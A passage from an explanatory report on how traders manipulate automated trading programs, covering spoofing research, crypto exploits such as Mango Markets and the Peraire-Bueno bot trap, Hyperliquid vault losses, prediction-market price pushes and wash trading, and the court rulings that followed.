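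The simulations differ most from the real data in where spoofers place their orders. Wang and Wellman's spoofer did best with orders right behind the best bid, and Byrd found no difference between distances of three and eight. Fabre and Challet argue that real spoofers place orders deeper in the book, where they are less likely to trade, and that a model which ignores distance cannot describe the data. They cite Tao and colleagues (2022), who found that orders far from the best price may move it more than closer ones. Navinder Sarao kept his false orders at least three or four levels from the best price, so a learner that ignores only the second level would have had no protection against them.

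Eun Jung Lee, Kyong Shik Eom and Kyung Suh Park studied Korea Exchange records that identified individual accounts, and found that spoofers usually chose volatile shares in small companies. Such shares tend to have less depth, so this finding supports the simulations, in which Gu and colleagues' spoofer earned the most in thin markets.

Fabre and Challet's records include the time, size and price of each order, but not who placed it or who traded in response. The records therefore cannot confirm that programs that read the order book bear the losses, as they did in the simulations. The most direct evidence on that point is still the trading firms' testimony at Coscia's trial.

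## Crypto bots and liquidation systems with public rules, 2020–2026

On a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain, outsiders can often read an automated trader's rules directly. Programs stored on the ledger lend money, exchange tokens and close failing positions, and anyone can read their code. The balances they act on are usually public too, as are many pending orders. Coscia, by contrast, had to learn from the screen that other firms' programs follow a lopsided order book, and the Norwegian day traders needed several trades to work out Timber Hill's pricing.

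When a trading program's rules are public, a manipulator can be almost certain how it will react. The manipulator then mainly needs to trigger that reaction for less money than it brings in, and must consider whether the program's operators will intervene.

In an early case in February 2020, an attacker took more than $600,000 from bZx, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain. The attacker used a flash loan, a loan taken out and repaid within a single transaction, to push up the price of a token in the thinly traded market that bZx used as its price source. bZx then lent against the token at the inflated price. The flash loan funded the purchases, so the attacker needed almost no money of their own.

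### Mango Markets and the price of its own token

Mango Markets let users deposit crypto, trade perpetual futures and borrow other users' deposits against their collateral. It counted unrealised profits on the futures as collateral. One of the contracts followed the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, and an oracle supplied that price from three outside exchanges. MNGO was thinly traded on all three.

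On 11 October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg put about $5 million into each of two Mango accounts. One account sold the other contracts on more than 480 million MNGO at roughly 4 cents per token. He took almost no risk on this trade, since one account's gain was the other's loss. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that supplied prices to the oracle, and the token's price rose about thirteenfold within half an hour.

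Each one-cent rise added about $4.8 million to the paper profit of the account that had bought the contracts. At 50 cents the profit was more than $200 million, and the token purchases that pushed up the price cost far less because few tokens were for sale. Eisenberg could not have sold his contracts at that price, but he borrowed about $110 million of other users' crypto against the paper profit and withdrew it. The price of MNGO then collapsed, leaving collateral worth much less than the loans. Taking the price from three exchanges gave little protection because trading was thin on all three. Averaging the price over time would have forced him to keep it high for longer.

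Eisenberg identified himself within days and later returned about $67 million under a deal that Mango's token holders approved. The deal included a promise not to pursue a criminal investigation, but this promise did not bind the government. At his trial he maintained that he had used a "successful and legal trading strategy", according to *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, an article on the crypto news site DL News. In April 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

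Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions in May 2025. He threw out the commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in New York, where too little of the conduct had taken place. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain money by deception. Mango had no terms of service, and the judge found no evidence that pressing its "borrow" button committed a user to repay anything. In his view, the button could just as well have been labeled "access collateral". He also found that Eisenberg had not lied about the value of his collateral, because the platform measured it automatically.

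Prosecutors appealed the acquittal, arguing in their brief of 22 December 2025 that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They also pointed to the statement in Mango's user guide that borrowers must pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above 0% until they repay. The guide is their best evidence, though a reader could take the ratio as a description of the software, which liquidates accounts that fall below 0%. No ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December 2026, so the acquittal stood. If the prosecutors win, the court can restore the jury's verdict on wire fraud.

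### Bait for bots that trade around pending orders

An Ethereum user's order to buy a token usually waits in public view until a validator adds it to the ledger. Validators are computers that take turns adding a block of transactions every 12 seconds. Some bots scan the waiting orders and trade just before and after them, which traders call sandwiching.

Suppose a token costs 10.00 and each 100 tokens bought or sold raises or lowers its price by 0.05. A user is about to buy 200 tokens, which would cost 2,015. A bot sees the order and buys 200 tokens first, 100 at 10.05 and 100 at 10.10. The user then buys at 10.15 and 10.20, and the bot sells at 10.15 and 10.10. The bot gains 10, and the user pays 20 more than without the bot.

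Another user's pending purchase triggers the bot, which buys before that purchase and sells after it has raised the price. The bot's profit depends on this order, so bot owners submit the three trades as a package that is supposed to go into the block unchanged. Most validators use software called MEV-Boost, which hides a block's contents from the validator until the validator has signed for it.

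In April 2023, the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno set a trap for three traders' sandwich bots. As DL News describes in *Court dispatch*, they set up more than a dozen validators. When Ethereum picked one of these validators to add a block, the brothers sent out orders to buy tokens that hardly anyone traded. The bots responded by spending about $25 million on the same tokens, expecting to resell them moments later. The validator sent an invalid signature, but a bug in MEV-Boost made it reveal the block's contents anyway. The brothers then replaced their purchases with sales, which gave them the bots' $25 million and left the bots with tokens they could not resell.

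The brothers exploited both the bots' predictable response to the bait and the bot owners' trust in the order of the trades. Without the bug, the brothers' purchases would have gone through as sent, and the bots would have made their usual profit at the brothers' expense. Flashbots, which makes MEV-Boost, fixed the bug within 24 hours.

A federal grand jury indicted the brothers in May 2024. The law firm Steptoe believed theirs was the first federal criminal trial over this kind of trading. Prosecutors called the scheme a "bait and switch", while the defence compared it to "stealing a base in baseball", according to the crypto news outlet Unchained. The trial lasted three weeks, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 after the jurors failed to agree in three days of deliberation (Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025)).

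The government asked for a retrial to begin as early as February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025). Judge Clarke decided to rule first on the brothers' request to dismiss the charges, and on 16 November 2026 she acquitted them, finding no evidence of a material misrepresentation. In her view, the trades also "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

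The brothers' acquittal is probably harder to overturn than Eisenberg's. In 1977 the US Supreme Court held that the government cannot appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after a jury has deadlocked, because a successful appeal would lead to a second trial. Eisenberg's jury convicted him, so an appeal court could restore the verdict without a second trial.

### The exchange vault that cannot refuse a position

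When Hyperliquid, a perpetual futures exchange, liquidates a position that the order book is too thin to absorb, a vault called HLP takes over the position and tries to close it. Ordinary users fund the vault, share its profits and losses, and must leave their deposits in place for four days. In effect, the vault is a trader that must accept a losing position whenever a published condition is met.

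In March 2025, a trader on Hyperliquid deposited about $15 million and built a $307 million position in ether. When the exchange liquidated the position, Hyperliquid's vault lost about $4 million, roughly 1% of its funds, as The Block reported in *HYPE drops 8.5% amid $4 million HLP vault loss*. Some users suspected that the trader had withdrawn collateral on purpose so that the vault would have to take over a position too large to sell at the market price. Ether is one of the most heavily traded crypto assets, and the loss was only 1.3% of the position.

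The next target was the much thinner market for JELLYJELLY, or JELLY, a small memecoin (a token that starts as a joke and has no business behind it). On 26 March 2025 a trader bet against the token. Blockworks put the bet at $8 million in *A perp too far*. The trader then bought JELLY on other markets, which raised its price, and Hyperliquid moved the losing bet to the vault. The trader had also placed bets that the price would rise, according to the news aggregator CryptoRank.

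An example with invented figures shows why holding both bets can be profitable. With a token's price at $0.01, a trader uses one account to bet that the price will rise and another to bet that it will fall. Each bet covers 100 million tokens, and each account holds $200,000 of collateral. As the trader pushes the price up to $0.05, the vault takes over the losing bet at $0.012, when that account's collateral is gone.

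| Party | Result when the price reaches $0.05 |
|---|---|
| Account that bet on a rise | gain of $4.0 million |
| Account that bet on a fall | loss of $0.2 million |
| Vault | loss of $3.8 million |

The trader gains $3.8 million, less the cost of raising the price, and the vault's depositors pay for it. Eisenberg's two accounts worked similarly, but he collected his gain by borrowing other users' deposits. In both cases, the trader's loss is limited to the collateral in one account while the gain in the other keeps growing.

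Hyperliquid's vault was down more than $10 million at its worst point. The exchange's validators then voted to delist the JELLY contract, and the exchange closed every position at $0.0095, close to the price at which the trader had bet against the token. The vault ended with a profit. Users who had bet on a rise lost their gains. The Defiant, a crypto news site, reported that after protests the exchange's foundation agreed to pay them as though their positions had closed at $0.037555, a difference of about $28,000 per million tokens. The refund excluded accounts the exchange had flagged.

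Hyperliquid also limited how much of the vault's money could go into failing positions and set a maximum loss, beyond which it would forcibly close the winning positions on the other side. It tied the total size of bets on each token to the token's market value and let validators decide on delistings by open vote.

These limits did not prevent another large loss. According to the crypto news site ForkLog, on 12 November 2025 someone withdrew $3 million from the exchange OKX, spread it over 19 accounts and began buying contracts on POPCAT, another memecoin. The trader also placed about $20 million of buy orders at $0.21, which made it look as though the price could not easily fall below that level. The trader's total position grew to about $30 million, ten times the collateral, so a 10% fall in the price would wipe out the collateral.

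The trader then withdrew the wall. With few other buyers waiting, the price fell, and Hyperliquid liquidated the position within seconds. The trader lost the $3 million, and the vault took over more than $25 million of POPCAT contracts, The Defiant reported in *Large POPCAT Trades Result in $5 Million Loss for Hyperliquid Vault*. The vault lost $4.9 million on the contracts, and Hyperliquid's staff eventually closed the position by hand.

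The public ledger records the accounts, orders and losses, but the trader's motive is guesswork. ForkLog quotes an analyst, posting as MLM, who believed the trader had deliberately attacked the exchange. The withdrawal of the wall supports this, because someone simply betting on a higher price had no obvious reason to cancel the orders holding it up. The trader may still have cancelled them for another reason, such as a sudden loss of nerve.

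The trader may also have made money elsewhere. A bet of about $15 million against POPCAT on another exchange would have earned back the $3 million if the price fell by 20%. The gain could also have come from Hyperliquid. Every perpetual future has someone on the other side, so the $7.9 million that the trader and the vault lost went to other users, apart from fees. If the trader also controlled accounts that received 38% of that money, those gains would have covered the $3 million loss. The ledger does not name account owners, so it cannot show whether this happened.

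In April 2026 the vault again had to take over failing positions, this time in a memecoin called FARTCOIN.

### Whether published code sets the limits of fair play

Some supporters of blockchain finance hold that "code is law", meaning that any action the software permits is legitimate. They reasonably argue that a user of a service with no terms, no staff to ask and no regulator has only the code to go by. If a court can later discover unwritten rules, nobody can know in advance which profitable trades are crimes. Coin Center, a crypto policy group, made a similar complaint in the Peraire-Bueno case, telling the court that prosecutors were imposing an "alien code of conduct" on validators and that a conviction would discourage people from taking part.

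Prosecutors answered that software does not change the nature of a fraud, just as a bank's use of programs to approve loans does not make it legal to deceive the bank. They added that people controlled Mango's algorithm and were able to pause it after Eisenberg's trades. The bank comparison best fits a borrower who types a false income into an application, and Eisenberg typed in nothing false. He is more like a borrower who bids up the price of some shares and then pledges them as collateral. That lender would have a strong complaint about market manipulation, whether or not the borrower had lied.

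Subramanian's ruling leaves room for that complaint. As the law firm WilmerHale notes in *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), the judge accepted that a platform's design can define what its users may expect of one another. But he did not apply this to the purchases of MNGO on outside exchanges, which he judged by their effect on the broader market. Traders there had not agreed to Mango's code and saw a price that one buyer had distorted for his own purposes. He vacated the commodities convictions because of where the trial took place, so the ruling does not make pushing up the price lawful.

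The lawyers in the Peraire-Bueno case disagreed over whether the brothers had made any false statement to the bots. James Peraire-Bueno's lawyer, Patrick Looby, told Judge Clarke at a hearing in early 2026 that placing the bait orders was not a promise about the sequence of trades in the block. The prosecutor, Danielle Kudla, replied that the brothers had designed the orders to lure those particular bots. The bots' owners had testified that they would not have let the programs trade if they had known what would follow.

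The prosecutors had better evidence of a shared rule than in Eisenberg's case. MEV-Boost had no terms of service, but its specifications said it was meant to prevent validators from altering blocks. Ethereum also fined the brothers automatically for the invalid signature. Clarke asked whether that penalty worked like a rule, and Looby called it a "disincentive". Clarke's decision largely followed this view. As quoted in *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million* (Pearl, 2026), she wrote that a signature "identifies which validator is proposing the block" so that the network's economic incentives can work. On this reading, a validator who signs and then breaks the rules accepts a penalty but does not lie to anyone.

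This conclusion is harder to reconcile with the spoofing cases. Coscia's spoof orders were also genuine messages that he was free to cancel, and they also misled programs, yet the Seventh Circuit treated them as deception. However, Congress had explicitly banned spoofing on the futures exchanges, and no such ban covered the brothers' trades. Clarke also limited her ruling to the charges before her, writing that the question was not whether the conduct was "right or moral", or whether it broke laws that prosecutors had not used.

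The victims' own conduct probably weakened both sides' moral claims. The bots made money by raising the prices other users paid, and their owners relied on seeing orders before anyone acted on them. Someone who sets a trap for such a bot has a better excuse than someone who empties a lending service, whose depositors had not tried to profit from anyone's mistake. The fraud charges gave the judges little reason to weigh this difference, since both cases depended on whether the defendant had made a false statement.

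Hyperliquid's validators closed the JELLY contract at a price well below the market. If published code defines fair play, the trader who pushed up the price followed the rules and the exchange broke them. Blockworks called the intervention a "validator put", after the put option, which guarantees its owner a sale price however far the market falls. It protected Hyperliquid's vault, while users on the other side of the vault's bet had to wait for a refund.

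## Lasting price pushes and fake volume on prediction markets, 2012–2026

On Hyperliquid, a pushed price had to last only until the vault took over the losing bet. On a prediction market, it can matter for much longer because newspapers, campaigns and trading programs use the price as the probability of an event. Tests of such markets between 1998 and 2009 mostly found that pushed prices recovered within a day. Later evidence shows a push can last for weeks, or as long as someone keeps paying for it.

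### The Romney buyer on Intrade

Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, examined every trade in the 2012 US presidential market on Intrade, where 6,300 accounts wagered more than $230 million. Each contract paid $10 if its candidate won and was priced as a percentage of that sum. One account, called Trader B in the paper, almost always bet on Mitt Romney, either by buying his contracts or by selling Barack Obama's. In the last two weeks before the election, it supplied a third of all the money bet on Romney. It lost $6.9 million when Obama won.

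On the afternoon of Election Day, there were bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at prices between 28 and 30, and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 or 71. Together these orders tied up about $200,000. The price of an Obama contract rose on Betfair, a British betting exchange, but stayed near 70 on Intrade for several hours. From 7:30 pm Trader B spent more than $375,000 in 90 minutes to hold it there. Traders who disagreed needed over $100,000 to push the price past these orders, and they could not send new money to Intrade at short notice. At about 9 pm, as voting ended in the last swing state, Trader B withdrew, and the Obama price quickly rose to Betfair's level. About an hour later Trader B returned with bids for Romney at a lower price, and the gap between the two exchanges reopened.

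Unlike Coscia's false orders, most of these orders traded, so Trader B paid for the effect. Arbitrage programs may have helped spread it to Obama's price. Only one candidate could win, so the two contracts together could never pay more than 100. With a Romney bid at 30, a program could sell both contracts at a guaranteed profit whenever someone bid more than 70 for Obama. Intrade's busiest account traded this way and closed more than half of its positions within the same millisecond. Rothschild and Sethi do not measure how far such programs reinforced the ceiling on Obama's price.

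They weigh three explanations for Trader B's behaviour:

- **A sincere bet on Romney.** Romney contracts were consistently cheaper on Betfair, but Betfair was harder to use, especially for Americans.
- **A hedge against losses elsewhere.** In 2004, share prices had risen and fallen with the Republican candidate's chances. In 2012 they did not. When Obama performed badly in the first debate, the S&P 500 future fell slightly, if it moved at all.
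- **Political manipulation.** A higher Romney price might have encouraged donors, campaign workers and voters. Campaigns and their supporters spent more than $2.6 billion on that presidential race, so $6.9 million was a small sum by comparison.

Rothschild and Sethi find the third explanation the most plausible, though they say the evidence is inconclusive. One-sided betting is weak evidence, since 87% of the traders in the two main contracts never changed sides. The Election Day orders are better evidence, because Trader B kept buying at about 30 while the news got worse, when a sincere buyer could have let the price fall and bought more cheaply. The political effect was probably small, because observers noticed the strange order book that afternoon and could compare Intrade with Betfair.

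### Random pushes in 817 markets

One episode cannot show what the price would have done without the push. Rasooly and Rozzi solved this by pushing prices at random on Manifold, a site where users create their own markets and bots do much of the trading. At the time, users could not convert its currency, mana, back into dollars, but they could donate their winnings to charity at 100 mana to the dollar, and the site ranked them by earnings. Manifold's forecasts were nevertheless well calibrated, with events priced at 40% happening about 40% of the time.

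A pricing program takes the other side of each trade on Manifold. In the simplest case it holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares and sets the price of "yes" at

n / (n + y).

When someone spends x on "yes" shares, the program adds x "yes" shares and x "no" shares to its holdings, then gives the buyer enough "yes" shares to return the product of its two holdings to its previous value. If it starts with 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. A buyer who spends about 106 mana, or $1.06, receives about 201 "yes" shares and raises the price to 55%, where it stays until somebody trades again.

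Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They raised the price by five percentage points in the first group, lowered it by five in the second and left the third alone. The sample excluded markets with fewer than ten traders and markets that would cost more than 200 mana ($2) to move. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and again after 60 days.

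| Time since the push | Gap between raised and lowered markets | Share of the push undone |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | – |
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

Most of the first month's recovery came in the first week. How much of the gap closed in that week depended on the kind of market. The remaining gap was statistically significant at every stage, including after 60 days.

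| Market characteristic | Undone in 7 days, with it | Undone in 7 days, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the day before the push | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| At least the median number of traders | 33% | 17% |
| At least the median total volume | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. The differences for Metaculus and the number of traders fall just short, and the difference for total volume could easily be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these characteristics at random, so a busy market may recover faster for some other reason, such as an easier question. But the pattern matches their model, in which a push lasts longer when traders treat the price itself as information.

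They repeated the test in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars at close to one for one. This time they moved prices by four points, which cost an average of $15.72 a market. Part of the gap remained after six days, so the effect persisted with real money, although the sums were still small. The experiment was cut short when Manifold closed these markets in February 2025.

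### Why pushed prices recovered faster in earlier tests

The Iowa traders and Camerer's racetrack bettors could judge a price using other information. A typical Manifold market had about 27 traders, and few people elsewhere were forecasting its question. Prices recovered about twice as much in a week on questions that Metaculus also covered.

The size of the push probably matters too. When the Bush contract collapsed in 2004, its new price was plainly wrong unless something dramatic had happened, and buyers corrected it within minutes. A move from 50% to 55% looks like a response to ordinary news. Rasooly and Rozzi's much larger sample could also detect smaller effects than the Iowa test could.

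They suspect their results understate the danger, because a real manipulator could push the same market repeatedly. They also predict a push of a given size would last longer in a very large market, where undoing it costs more. Intrade offers some evidence against this, since the Obama price recovered quickly once Trader B stopped buying. But Betfair was running a market on the same election, and few large markets on obscure questions exist to test the prediction.

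### Wealthy traders and followers who copy the price

Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated an election market in which one rich trader, a "whale", never changes its mind. The other 100 bettors receive noisy but unbiased information about the true probability. Each bettor buys more when its own estimate is further above the price, in proportion to its budget. The price settles where purchases and sales balance, which leaves an error of

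ρ × Δ,

where ρ is the whale's share of all the money in the market and Δ is how far its belief is from the truth. A whale that holds 30% of the money and values a 50-cent contract at 60 cents therefore keeps the price at about 53 cents. In the simulations, the whale needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error, or some 67 times the average budget of the others. Well-informed bettors profited at its expense.

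The model also includes followers who adjust their own estimates towards the market price. If every other bettor gives the price a weight of h and the truth a weight of 1 − h, the same balance of purchases and sales gives an error of

ρ × Δ / (ρ + (1 − ρ) × (1 − h)).

For the whale with 30% of the money, the error grows from 3 cents without followers to 4.6 cents when h is one half. If everyone else only copies the price, nobody opposes the whale and the error reaches the full 10 cents. In the simulations, however, moderate copying barely slowed the market's recovery from a shock, while complete copying slowed it and made the price swing back and forth. A program that uses the market price as its only estimate of the probability is the most extreme kind of follower.

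In this model, the other bettors keep receiving good information, which helps the price recover. Bettors on a little-known primary may not get any. The whale also has to keep paying. In 2024 a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket, a crypto-based prediction market, and temporarily raised his odds. Trump won, so this whale was right and Trader B was wrong, but other traders could not have told them apart from the size of their bets alone.

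### How thin the markets were in 2026

Almost no one could own 40% of the money in a presidential market, but most markets are much smaller. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on the 2026 congressional elections, on Polymarket, its American sister platform, and Kalshi, a federally regulated American exchange. Traders had bet $133 million by 10 August. On Kalshi, 95% of the volume was in 50 of the 470 races.

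Three months before the vote, 87% of Polymarket's congressional markets had attracted less than $10,000, and $100 was enough to move the price by at least five cents in 69% of those with current order books. In 2024 only 8% of the eventual volume had arrived by that stage, so markets on the best-known races had time to become more liquid. In *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use*, Baird-Remba (2026) reported that patchy trading also gave orders an outsize effect on the prices of contracts on financial events.

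A few hundred dollars could move the odds by ten points in Kalshi markets with about $16,000 of trading, according to an August 2026 article in the Thai business newspaper bangkokbiznews (2026). A CNN analyst had cited Kalshi's odds on the next Speaker of the House from a market of that size. The article's headline makes a broader claim about Polymarket, that a few hundred dollars could make a candidate look like the favourite. The article names no source for the calculation, but Bloomberg is the likely origin, since the article credits Bloomberg News for another passage and discloses Bloomberg's own business with the two platforms.

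The size of the effect is plausible, since it agrees with the Data Collective's figure of $100 for five cents. But a ten-point rise makes a candidate the favourite only if they are already close to the lead. In the article's main example, one Polymarket user spent over $44,000 early in 2026 on contracts betting that Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, would become governor of California. His odds reached 96% while polls gave him about 4%. Other traders gradually brought the price down, but by then the *New York Post* and others had reported a surge of support.

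Odds can differ from polls without manipulation. San José Spotlight reported Mahan at 13% in a $4 million Kalshi market while polls had him under 5%, but traders may have expected him to gain ground. KQED's *What Can Prediction Markets Tell Us About the California Governor's Race?* included a warning that nobody yet knew how much one trader could influence the listed odds.

How such a spike affects a trading program depends on the program's rule. A bot that compared Polymarket with Kalshi would have sold at 96 cents and helped to correct the price. A bot that bought whenever odds rose sharply would have paid up to 96 cents for a contract that, judging by the polls, was worth a few cents.

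### Wash trading on Polymarket

A program can avoid thin markets by trading only where volume is high, if that volume is genuine. Rajiv Sethi, who had studied Intrade, and his Columbia University colleagues Allen Sirolly, Hongyao Ma and Yash Kanoria tested whether the volume on Polymarket was genuine. Beyoud (2025) reported their results that November in *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds*.

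Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so the researchers could see which wallets (blockchain accounts) traded with each other. Their algorithms searched for groups of wallets that often traded among themselves and seldom with anyone else, and flagged 14% of 1.26 million wallets. Trading the researchers classed as artificial averaged 25% of the volume over three years, but the share varied widely.

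| Period or type of market | Estimated share of wash trading |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | about 60% |
| May 2025 | about 5% |
| Early October 2025 | about 20% |
| Sports markets | 45% |
| Election markets | 17% |

The researchers call these figures estimates and do not claim to have proved who the wash traders are. A pattern of trades cannot prove who owns two wallets. The method could miss a wash trader who also dealt with strangers, and it could wrongly flag a small circle of genuine traders. It also would not work on Kalshi, which does not publish its trades on a blockchain.

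The likely motive was to earn a new digital token rather than to move the odds. Polymarket's founder had hinted at such a token, and crypto companies often give new tokens to their most active users. Polymarket charged no transaction fees at the time, so trading back and forth between one's own wallets cost almost nothing. Wash trading tended to peak after rumours about the token, while genuine trading peaked after news. The study did not accuse Polymarket itself of taking part.

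### Programs that trust volume or copy wallets

Suppose a bot trades only in markets with at least $10,000 of volume. Two wallets with the same owner can pass 1,000 contracts back and forth at 50 cents, adding $500 of volume each time, and reach the threshold after 20 trades. These trades add no genuine orders to the book, so a $100 order may still move the price by five cents. The bot can now trade in the kind of market its filter was meant to exclude. Subtracting the 25% average would not solve this, because wash trading varies widely between markets and months.

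Genuine volume can also mislead a filter. More than $600 million of Polymarket's election trading took place after the races had ended, according to a *Wired* report relayed in Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026). The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) describes high-frequency traders who exploit the delay between an event and the official close of its market. Their trades add to total volume but provide little evidence of how well the market priced the race beforehand.

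Bots that copy successful wallets face a related problem. A trader who owns two wallets can have one buy 1,000 contracts from the other at 40 cents and sell them back at 60. The first wallet shows a $200 profit and the second an equal loss, so the owner gains nothing. A program that ranks wallets by profit will still rate the first wallet highly. It may then copy that wallet's purchases in a thin market, where the owner can sell to it at the higher price.

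This is inferred from how the programs work, not from a documented loss. The Columbia researchers' evidence, as Beyoud reports it, shows large-scale false volume but does not show that any particular bot traded because of it. The Data Collective found a surge in AI trading bots that use news and market signals, but did not measure how many rely on volume or copy other wallets.

Intrade's records show that trading activity is a poor guide to skill even when the trades are genuine. The largest account by volume made $61,871 from arbitrage, so someone copying its trades a second later would have missed the profit. Trader B had the second-largest volume.

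## Prediction contracts settled on a live price: XRP and Bitcoin, 2026

Trader B could prop up Mitt Romney's odds on Intrade but could not change the votes. Traders can more easily change the outcome of contracts that pay according to an asset's price, such as Polymarket's "up or down" contracts. Each covers a short period, such as 15 minutes. An "up" share pays $1 if a crypto asset ends the period at or above its starting price, and a "down" share pays $1 if it ends lower.

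In 1992 the economists Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi modelled a trader who takes a position in a cash-settled contract, then trades the underlying asset to move the settlement price. Polymarket's contracts gave traders far more chances to try this than older markets had, because they opened and settled around the clock, some every five minutes.

### The XRP trade of 17 January

A Polymarket account named a4385 appears to have used this method on a contract on the crypto token XRP, which ran from 12:45 to 1:00 pm New York time on Saturday. CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Trader Nets $233K Exploiting Weekend Liquidity* and MEXC's *Trader wins $233K betting on XRP’s 5% drop on Polymarket*, a news article that the crypto exchange MEXC reposted, describe much the same sequence:

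1. The account bought "up" shares and kept buying while XRP slipped about 0.3% below its starting price. By the tenth minute an "up" share cost about 70 cents.
2. Market-making bots, many of them run by solo developers, sold to it. XRP was down, so the bots treated the shares as overpriced and sold more as the price climbed. The account ended up with about 77,000 shares at an average of 48 cents.
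3. Two minutes before the close, someone bought $1 million of XRP on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, and lifted the price by about 0.5%. That was enough to bring XRP from 0.3% below its starting price to about 0.2% above it.
4. Each "up" share paid $1. The buyer on Binance then sold the XRP, and its price fell back.

The account's early purchases baited the bots into selling by raising the share price. Without those sales, the account would have had to buy from other holders in a thin market and would probably have paid more. The bots' pricing was sound if nobody interfered, because with five minutes left and XRP down 0.3%, an "up" share was worth much less than 70 cents. But their formula left out the possibility that the buyer would move the price of XRP.

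### What the trade earned

The shares cost $36,960 and paid $77,000, a gain of $40,040, but the trader also had to pay to raise the price on Binance. If a $1 million purchase lifts the price steadily by 0.5%, the buyer pays an average of 0.25% above the starting price, or $2,500 extra. If the price then falls back before the buyer sells, the sale pushes it 0.5% lower and brings in $2,500 less than it would have at the starting price. The two trades together cost about $5,000 before fees, or less if the buyer sells before the price has fully fallen back. PolymarketHistory, a data source that both articles cite, put the actual cost at about $6,200.

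| | Push succeeds | Push fails |
|---|---|---|
| Payout on 77,000 shares | $77,000 | $0 |
| Cost of the shares | −$36,960 | −$36,960 |
| Cost of the push | −$6,200 | −$6,200 |
| Result | $33,840 | −$43,160 |

The trade was worth trying only if the push had more than a 56% chance of deciding the contract. The trader could raise that chance by waiting until the last minutes, when few other orders could undo the push.

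Both articles nevertheless put the profit at $233,000, and MEXC attributes it to this one contract, which is impossible because 77,000 shares can pay at most $77,000. The figure makes sense as a total for several contracts. About seven trades of this size would produce it, and CoinMarketCap reports that the account repeated the tactic in other thin weekend markets.

The accounts contain other inaccuracies. CoinMarketCap places the trade "late Saturday night", though the contract it describes closed at 1 pm in New York. MEXC's headline wrongly states that the trader bet on a fall. CoinMarketCap says the bots lost a year of profits, but the post MEXC quotes attributes that loss to a single bot and adds that some owners shut theirs down in time. Most of the detail comes from PolymarketHistory and a pseudonymous trader, PredictTrader. Polymarket's blockchain shows who held the shares, but Binance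 does not publish who places orders, so the link between the $1 million purchase and the account remains an allegation, though the purchase's timing and direction make it plausible.

In *Prediction Markets Face a Pricing Infrastructure Problem*, McCarthy blames contracts that settle on a single exchange's price and argues that blending prices from several exchanges would make such an attack too expensive. McCarthy writes for Kaiko, a data firm that sells blended prices. But the attacked contract probably settled on a blended price already. The rules of another 15-minute XRP contract from the same day, shown on Struct, a site that displays Polymarket data, specify a price feed from Chainlink, an oracle that combines prices from many exchanges.

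A blended price protects a contract when one exchange breaks down. In the crash of October 2025, according to McCarthy, Bitcoin fell to $100,000 on Kraken while the broader market stayed above $104,000. A blend gives less protection against a push on the biggest exchange, because the push spreads to the others. When XRP rises on Binance, arbitrage bots buy it wherever it is still cheap, which raises the price there too. The blend then follows Binance upwards without the manipulator having to buy on the other exchanges.

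The weekend also helped. McCarthy reports that trading volume halves at weekends and that the gap between XRP's prices on four exchanges briefly exceeded 0.18% that day, compared with the usual weekday gap of under 0.05%.

### Who pays, and why the market looks healthier

Dai and colleagues extended Kumar and Seppi's idea to contracts of this kind. Their model follows one "up" share through two orders on the spot market, where people trade the asset itself. One order arrives early and the other just before the close. In their numerical example, the asset ends up worth either 1 more or 1 less than the strike, the price that decides the contract. Each order has a 30% chance of coming from someone who knows which it will be, and otherwise comes from someone who buys or sells at random.

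The spot market maker sets its price at its best estimate of the asset's value. An early purchase moves that price to 0.30 above the strike, and an early sale moves it to 0.30 below. If the second order is the opposite of the first, the price returns to the strike. The contract settles on the final price plus a random error of up to 0.10 either way, which represents the gap between the price on one exchange and the oracle's price.

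A manipulator who owns an "up" share does nothing after an early purchase, since the contract will probably pay anyway, but buys the asset after an early sale. The market maker knows that this happens now and then, so after a late purchase it no longer raises the price all the way back to the strike. The price stops at about −0.03, so "up" shares pay less often for ordinary buyers who don't trade in the spot market.

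| Orders on the spot market | Probability | Chance that "up" pays, no manipulator | Chance that "up" pays, possible manipulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase, then purchase | 27% | 100% | 100% |
| Purchase, then sale | 23% | 50% | 50% |
| Sale, then purchase | 23% | 50% | 37% |
| Sale, then sale | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 50% | 47% |

An ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for a share worth 47 cents. A manipulator pays the same price but wins 69% of the time because they can make the late purchase themselves. Pushing the price costs an average of 14 cents a share, which leaves the manipulator a profit of about 5 cents.

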